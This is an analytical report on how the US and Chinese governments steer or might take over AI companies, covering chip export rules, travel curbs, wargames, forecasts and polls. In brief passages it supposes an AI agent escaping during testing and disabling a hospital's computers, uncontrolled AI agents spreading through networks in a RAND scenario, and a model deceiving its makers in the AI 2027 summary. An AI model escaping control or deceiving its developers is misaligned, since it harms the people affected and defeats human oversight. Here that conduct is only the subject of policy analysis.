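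It is less clear that the companies are using regulation to keep out competitors, as Stigler's theory suggests. California's main duties and Lieu's bill apply only above $500 million in revenue, so they cost a start-up little or nothing. Smaller laboratories have a better complaint about the August framework, because a secret list of trusted partners could favor large companies. More seriously, the voluntary measures may be too weak to restrain the companies that helped shape them. None of the accord's four layers, for example, limits the size or speed of a training run.

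In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt it. But a slowdown that applied to every company might not bankrupt any of them, and could save each the cost of trying to outspend the others. It would also protect the companies now in the lead. The executives' support for a slowdown is consistent with both fear and self-interest. Their position on the FRONTIER Act's emergency power over their own training runs will be better evidence of their motives.

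## China's control of its AI companies, and its dealings with the United States

The Chinese government has powers over its AI companies that American officials lack. It can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing to register it, and it can stop a researcher from leaving the country. Yet most leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, are private companies. The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes this arrangement better than "nationalization" does.

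### Steering without ownership

AI start-ups need money and chips, and the Chinese state can supply both. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the AI developer Zhipu. State-owned companies also build data centers and rent out capacity. According to The Cairo Review, the five-year plan for 2026–2030 covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and a national system for monitoring and directing compute. A start-up that depends on a state-owned data center has good reason to work on the plan's priorities.

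A Chinese start-up can train a model without a permit, but rules in force since August 2023 require it to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company tests the model and files the results with provincial officials, who run their own tests before the national regulator decides. Under the technical standard, at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. "Security" here is largely political, since the banned content includes anything that incites people to overthrow the state. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

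Registration therefore works much like the licensing that Trump's June order rejected. But like most Western rules, it does not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

A company that holds personal data on more than a million users also needs a security review before it lists shares abroad. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021 despite regulators' concerns. Within days officials ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later fined the company about $1.2 billion.

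If a start-up becomes influential, the Chinese state may buy a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state-backed investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These stakes resemble the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, though Beijing seems to have used them mainly to influence news and video platforms.

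The company must also let employees who belong to the Communist Party form a party organization, which party rules require wherever there are at least three members. The organization takes part in major decisions in a state-owned company. It has less formal power in a private one, and outsiders rarely learn how much it influences managers.

The state is also a large customer of China's AI companies. Its "AI Plus" policy promotes AI in industry, public services and science, and government offices and state-owned companies decide whose models to buy.

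### What Beijing did in 2025 and 2026

On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency banned foreign investment in Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the parties to cancel its sale, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Manus had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta had bought it for about $2 billion. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* points out that the deal seemed to take place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singapore company. But Manus's parent had kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan, and regulators reportedly saw the move to Singapore as a way to take Chinese technology out of their reach, according to Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*.

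*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the order as probably the first publicly reported use of investment rules from 2021 to ban a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company. The order worked even though the sale had already closed and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products. In August, Manus said it would become independent again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

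The other confirmed measure is the travel rules that took effect on September 15. They let officials bar citizens who endanger China's "industrial or technological security" or break its technology export rules from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). In the same article, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said that outsiders will learn how broadly officials interpret these terms only from actual cases.

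Reports about particular AI researchers are less certain. In May, Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). In September, it reported that some of their spouses and children did too (carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Many outlets repeated these stories, but all of them relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so their coverage should count as one piece of evidence. The published travel rules make the reports more plausible.

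Other reports said that ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun had to get approval before accepting American investment. The planning agency's spokesman replied, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment" (Deng, *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*). That does not quite answer the reports, because requiring companies to get approval is different from requiring them to refuse investment.

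The evidence that Beijing directs chip purchases comes mainly from American officials. Trump said that China had refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The low demand could be due to instructions from Beijing or to companies' fear that Washington might cut off the supply again.

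Chinese officials can give such instructions privately, and a company that resisted them would gain little by telling a reporter. No Chinese court has published anything like Judge Lin's account of the Anthropic dispute. The known cases therefore probably understate how often the state intervenes, and they provide almost no evidence of how often companies refuse. The American officials who describe Chinese control also have their own policies to defend.

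### Private companies or state instruments?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize its AI labs because it can already get most of what it wants from them. Seizing a lab could also drive away the engineers, customers and foreign software developers that make it useful. Beijing seems to recognize this. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies, and official plans promise better pay and more movement of staff between companies and research institutes. The magazine expects formal nationalization only in extreme cases, such as a war.

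But steering can do some of the same damage. Bloomberg warned in May that travel limits might lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to appear on a list. jhallard's worry that American laboratories would lose staff after a takeover therefore applies to China even without one.

Many American analysts think that Chinese AI laboratories are already effectively nationalized. They can cite a 2017 law that requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and the lack of independent courts where a company could challenge an order. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, alleging that it had helped modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu denied the allegation.

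The Cairo Review replies that there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But a lack of evidence means less in China, where much of this work would be secret. The Chinese military can download open-weight models and adapt them without the developer's help, so military use of a model would not prove that its developer works for the military.

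There is, however, a little second-hand evidence that China's AI companies do things the state does not want. China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

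Both views imply that the Chinese government could make a laboratory obey on a matter it considered important, and they differ mostly on how often it tries. The state clearly has decisive influence over public release and foreign ownership, so in those areas China is closer to soft nationalization than the United States is. There is much less evidence that officials choose what the laboratories research or which models they train.

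### American control over Chinese development

The US government cannot regulate Chinese laboratories, but it can limit their access to American chips. Since October 2022, its export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. These controls are one of the few measures by any government aimed mainly at the development of frontier models.

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed export rules for some chips. Officials had previously refused licenses by default, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows them to consider sales of the H200 and weaker chips case by case. Conditions set out in the Federal Register limit shipments of each chip model to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. In November the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with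 a license, according to Bessent.

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips in foreign data centers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that earlier controls covered sales to these companies but did not stop such rentals. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries.

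The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is enough to run a model for many customers or train a small one, but far too few for a frontier training run. The rule counts connected data centers together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit.

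According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a license, whoever the final customer is. Officials see a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. No license is needed if the recipient is headquartered in the United States, but the recipient must then report monthly.

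The rule sets conditions on shipping chips, so the government does not have to show that using a computer over the internet is an export.

Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. The rentals also suggest this, since companies would be unlikely to go to that trouble if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. On the other hand, Chinese chipmakers now have 41 percent of their home market for AI chips, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. A ban on the best foreign chips raises that share even if Chinese chips are not competitive, but the extra sales give Chinese firms money to improve. Bessent says they are "probably many years behind",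 though he is defending the policy.

Nobody can measure the delay separately from other influences, because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips regardless of US policy, and better algorithms let laboratories do more with the chips they have.

### How each side reads the other

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Yet a week later China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials that American chipmakers and arms companies need. The suspension now ends on January 27, 2027 (Global Times' *China to continue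 suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)), so Beijing can still retaliate soon.

The Cairo Review warns that each government may see the other's domestic controls as preparation for conflict. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's values, but they overlooked that Anthropic sued, won in one court and kept its terms. American analysts make a similar mistake if they treat every Chinese rule on chatbots as a military measure.

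These readings can reinforce each other. When American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for chip controls, but they also suggest to Beijing that their laboratories belong to a state weapons program. That gives Beijing a reason to tighten control of its own companies, which Washington then sees as militarization. The June order against Anthropic may also have unintentionally helped Chinese companies, because a foreign customer who worries about losing access to an American model has more reason to choose a Chinese one with downloadable weights, which no government can switch off.

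### The dialogue and the incident channel

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which ended on September 25, 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one says "AI".

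The announcements did not explain what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

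Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at Larkfield, the imaginary American laboratory, and disables a hospital's computers in Shanghai. The channel between the two governments is useful only if the White House knows what happened, and no federal law requires Larkfield to tell it. California's law gives companies up to 15 days to report most incidents, and by then Beijing may have concluded that the US government attacked the hospital. China is better prepared in this respect, because its rules give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

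In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US announced its new chip rule. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

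Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This agreement goes beyond a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is known mainly from Bessent's remarks on television, and it would be hard for inspectors to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not.

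By early December, no public report had described a formal session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Neither the dialogue nor the channel would limit what either country's laboratories may train.

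## Simulations, forecasts and public opinion

No government has yet faced an AI system that its leaders believed would decide the country's fate. Researchers study how officials might respond to such a crisis by running role-playing exercises, writing detailed scenarios or asking forecasters for probabilities. Polls measure how much government control the public would support.

### Intelligence Rising

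In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, small teams play the US and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. All are trying to develop "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as offering a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and decides what its researchers will work on. A facilitator then determines what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

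*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, from organizations including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The US and Chinese governments eventually competed directly in "a large minority of games", often after nationalizing companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count, and they count public-private partnerships as "nationalisation". Chinese teams often took over companies outright late in the game. American teams more often formed partnerships, in which the government protected the company, which usually kept the final decision on deploying its AI. American teams very rarely used the Defense Production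 Act.

The game's rules partly explain this difference. An American team that tries to nationalize a company must pass an extra test, which represents opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The games therefore aren't independent evidence that a takeover is harder in the United States. The findings also come from three facilitators who helped design the game. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory.

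The players' free choices are more informative. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players on company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves. Government teams mostly reacted to problems after they appeared, and some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale.

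Nationalization combined with an international agreement gave players the best chance of a good outcome. But few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually cheated.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises, each about a single emergency. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. They discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since reported hundreds of simulations.

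*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computers. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

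The players most wanted fast analysis of AI models, tougher infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. None of these requires the government to own a laboratory. But many players noticed that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need the laboratories as partners. For another scenario, about an engineered virus, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists monitoring, early warning and better intelligence.

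Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players favored more aggressive action when they thought a rival could gain a lasting advantage by reaching AGI first, even though such action would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the theoretical argument that officials' beliefs about the stakes matter as much as the technology itself.

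Exercises like these can reveal pressures and missing options. But a player who nationalizes a company doesn't have to find $900 billion, face its lawyers or run for reelection, so the exercises can't show how often a real government would choose a particular option.

### How *AI 2027* brings in the government

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain. In early 2027, officials who have seen its latest model discuss nationalizing the company. The president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he adds security requirements to the company's defense contract instead.

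Then China steals the model's weights. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and employees soon need security clearances. In October somebody leaks a memo suggesting that the newest model is deceiving its makers. The government responds by placing people alongside OpenBrain's executives on a committee that oversees the company. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

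The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows the work down. In the ending where it does, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the computing power of rival American laboratories to OpenBrain. This is soft nationalization, since the government never buys the company.

Most of the American events in *AI 2027* are set in 2027, so it is too early to say whether they will happen. Some of the preparatory steps resemble real events, such as officials testing models before release and the June 2026 order barring Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models. But in the scenario the government gradually tightens its contract with the leading laboratory, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted a leading laboratory after contract talks broke down. The Pentagon turned to another supplier, but the government in the scenario cannot simply do the same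 because OpenBrain has a clear lead.

The story's account of China has already proved wrong. In it, China nationalizes AI research in mid-2026 and gathers the leading researchers and most new chips in one heavily guarded zone. In December, most leading Chinese developers were still private companies, although the state had restricted travel and foreign investment.

A scenario can show how one decision might lead to another, but adding detail makes it less likely to happen as described, even as it becomes more convincing. If a scenario has six steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six happening is only about 26 percent.

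In spring 2025 the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, also held a full-day scenario-planning exercise with people from government, academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most difficult possibilities, though it calls its findings preliminary.

### What forecasters expect

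*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports on a workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first "AIR-10" system, roughly meaning AI that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that it appeared in the United States by 2035. They studied historical cases such as the computer and the atomic bomb and discussed the question before giving their estimates, which averaged 34 percent.

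| How the government would do it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lead a consortium | 14% |
| Hire a single private contractor | 9% |
| Use a government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalize a private company | 4% |
| Legally compel a private company | 3% |

Only 7 of the 34 percentage points involve nationalizing or compelling a company. In most of the other cases, the government would pay for the work, much as it paid contractors in the Manhattan Project. The policy experts gave a government-led project a 40 percent chance, and the forecasters gave it 28 percent. The average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The workshop took place before the government's clashes with Anthropic in 2026.

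Public forecasting sites host more direct questions about a takeover. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers a takeover of "any US AI company or project" before 2029. Its 82 forecasters put the chance at 20 percent in November 2025, and the estimate was 23 percent in early June 2026. On Kalshi, where people bet real money, a contract pays out if the government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. Its price implied a 37 percent chance in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40 percent in early June, according to Octagon AI.

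Kalshi's market covers one more year than the Metaculus forecast, but that explains only part of the gap between them. If the yearly risk implied by the Metaculus forecast stayed constant, the chance by the end of 2029 would be about 30 percent. Kalshi's price is also weak evidence, because people had traded only 419 contracts, worth about $170 at 40 cents each. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason.

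Other questions define control so broadly that it can include regulation. *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, a play-money market on Manifold, counts it as control if the government seizes or copies OpenAI's technology, repeatedly pressures its chief executive into decisions that serve government objectives, or shuts the company down. The market's probability fell from 37 percent in November 2024 to 21 percent in February 2026.

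The Manifold market *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* counts "the power to override the board of directors and executive leadership" on decisions such as deploying models as functional control. Its estimated probability was 14 percent in April 2026, with very few traders. Two months later, the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's decision to offer two models to foreign users. This arguably met the market's definition for 18 days, though hardly anyone would call it a seizure of the company.

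Some of the forecasts come from very few people. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 75 percent chance of soft nationalization and a 40 percent chance of hard nationalization for at least one frontier company, but only two people had made forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, on whether a nationalized body will develop AGI first, had 69 forecasters, who put the chance at 12 percent at the end of 2024.

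There is no good forecast of nationalization. Forecasting questions define it differently, few people have answered them, and there are no earlier takeovers of AI laboratories to test forecasters' accuracy against. Still, the forecasts suggest that people who follow the subject consider a takeover before 2030 unlikely but plausible.

There are even fewer forecasts of milder control. In June, Metaculus users gave a 40 percent chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050, and a 9 percent chance that it would agree with China to limit frontier AI before 2029. Neither question covers a licensing law, which Congress is more likely to consider in 2027 than a government takeover.

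### Conditions that might lead to a takeover

The June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review gives no probabilities, but it names the conditions under which each government might go further. It expects Washington first to demand information, then to make some training and releases conditional on its approval, and then to bring the laboratories into defense work. Four triggers could push it to that last stage or beyond:

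1. A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in cyberattack, biology or autonomous research, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
2. Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
3. The military comes to depend on frontier models and wants guaranteed access.
4. A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American lead.

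The first trigger had arguably occurred by the time the analysis appeared, since Anthropic had already called an early version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely. The third was partly present when the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran. The government responded with testing, an export order and a search for other suppliers, but not with a takeover. This doesn't refute the analysis, in which the triggers only "could" move Washington, but it suggests that one or two of them are not enough.

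For Beijing, The Cairo Review lists five conditions:

1. A laboratory becomes indispensable but resists state guidance.
2. AI causes a major safety or political incident.
3. War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
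5. The state loses control over computing power because companies rely on foreign data centers or foreign investors.

Even then, The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would try stricter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions before seizing a company. The fifth condition has been partly met, because Chinese companies were renting chips abroad and the AI developer Manus had sold itself to Meta. China canceled the sale but did not nationalize Manus, which fits the prediction.

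These lists are one analyst's judgment, and the conditions are broad enough that some will probably occur whether or not a takeover follows. The lists are more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating how likely a takeover is.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little. In May, 77 percent of 1,002 registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

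The same Fox News poll made voters choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and 80 percent chose protection and 19 percent innovation. Innovation looked more popular when the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked adults about each goal separately. About half called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

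Question wording can change which age group seems more worried. In the Fox News poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over. On the AP-NORC poll's question of whether AI was developing too fast, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 and over.

Support for government authority also depends on the question asked. Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026, and 81 percent would let the federal government block the release of any AI system deemed risky. Only 49 percent said the government, rather than the companies, should have the final say on safety standards. The first question describes the system as risky, while agreeing with the second requires trusting officials' judgment in general. Thirty percent trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model was safe.

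The AP-NORC poll in fall 2026 found that 64 percent thought AI development was moving too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. In July 2023, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favors caution commissioned the 2023 poll. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the difference in results doesn't show that people became less worried.

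A halt has less support. In a Morning Consult poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 45 percent wanted the country to stop building data centers and 38 percent wanted it to continue. But the question was about electricity demand, so the poll is poor evidence of what people would think of pausing frontier model training.

Polls show majority support for partial public ownership. Verasight found that 69 percent supported Senator Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund when the question didn't name him, and 64 percent when it did. If Verasight gave each version to half its sample, the gap is barely larger than chance would produce. In August 2025, 62 percent thought the government should have a stake in companies that receive taxpayer support and are part of national security, according to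 The Washington Times (2025). That wording gives people a reason to agree, because taxpayers are already supporting the companies.

Support for a policy tends to be lower when a poll offers several options at once. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in July and let them choose any of seven ideas. The most popular, taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend, got 39.9 percent, though only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The lower support may partly reflect the policy itself, a tax rather than a stock transfer, but people also often approve of a proposal that they would not pick from a list.

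None of these questions is about whether the government should run an AI laboratory. They also measure attitudes rather than votes, and someone who wants more regulation may still choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion. The AP-NORC poll also found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.

### Where the methods disagree

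The polls suggest that a large majority would accept the public owning half of every major AI company, while the workshop put the chance that very advanced AI would be reached by nationalizing a company at only 4 percent. Both could be right, since Congress often doesn't act on popular ideas. But if AI became the main issue in an election, forecasts that assume today's politics would probably be too low. In Intelligence Rising, AI became the main election issue in only a few games, always near the end.

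The methods also gave different results on the Defense Production Act. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses it to reshape the industry. But players in Intelligence Rising rarely invoked it, and the workshop put the chance of legal compulsion at 3 percent. So far the players and the workshop look more accurate, because the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act and then dropped the threat.

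Real events have matched *AI 2027* better than the games on how quickly governments act. The Commerce Department got two models taken off the market in one evening. Governments in the games were usually too slow, but teams got only two actions every two years, so they could hardly have acted quickly.

The games, *AI 2027*, the workshop and The Cairo Review all suggest that a government would more likely work through private companies than seize them. These findings are not independent, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors used tabletop exercises to develop *AI 2027*, and many of the players, writers and forecasters have read the same arguments. Manifold's market on OpenAI rose by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, though the government had done nothing new.
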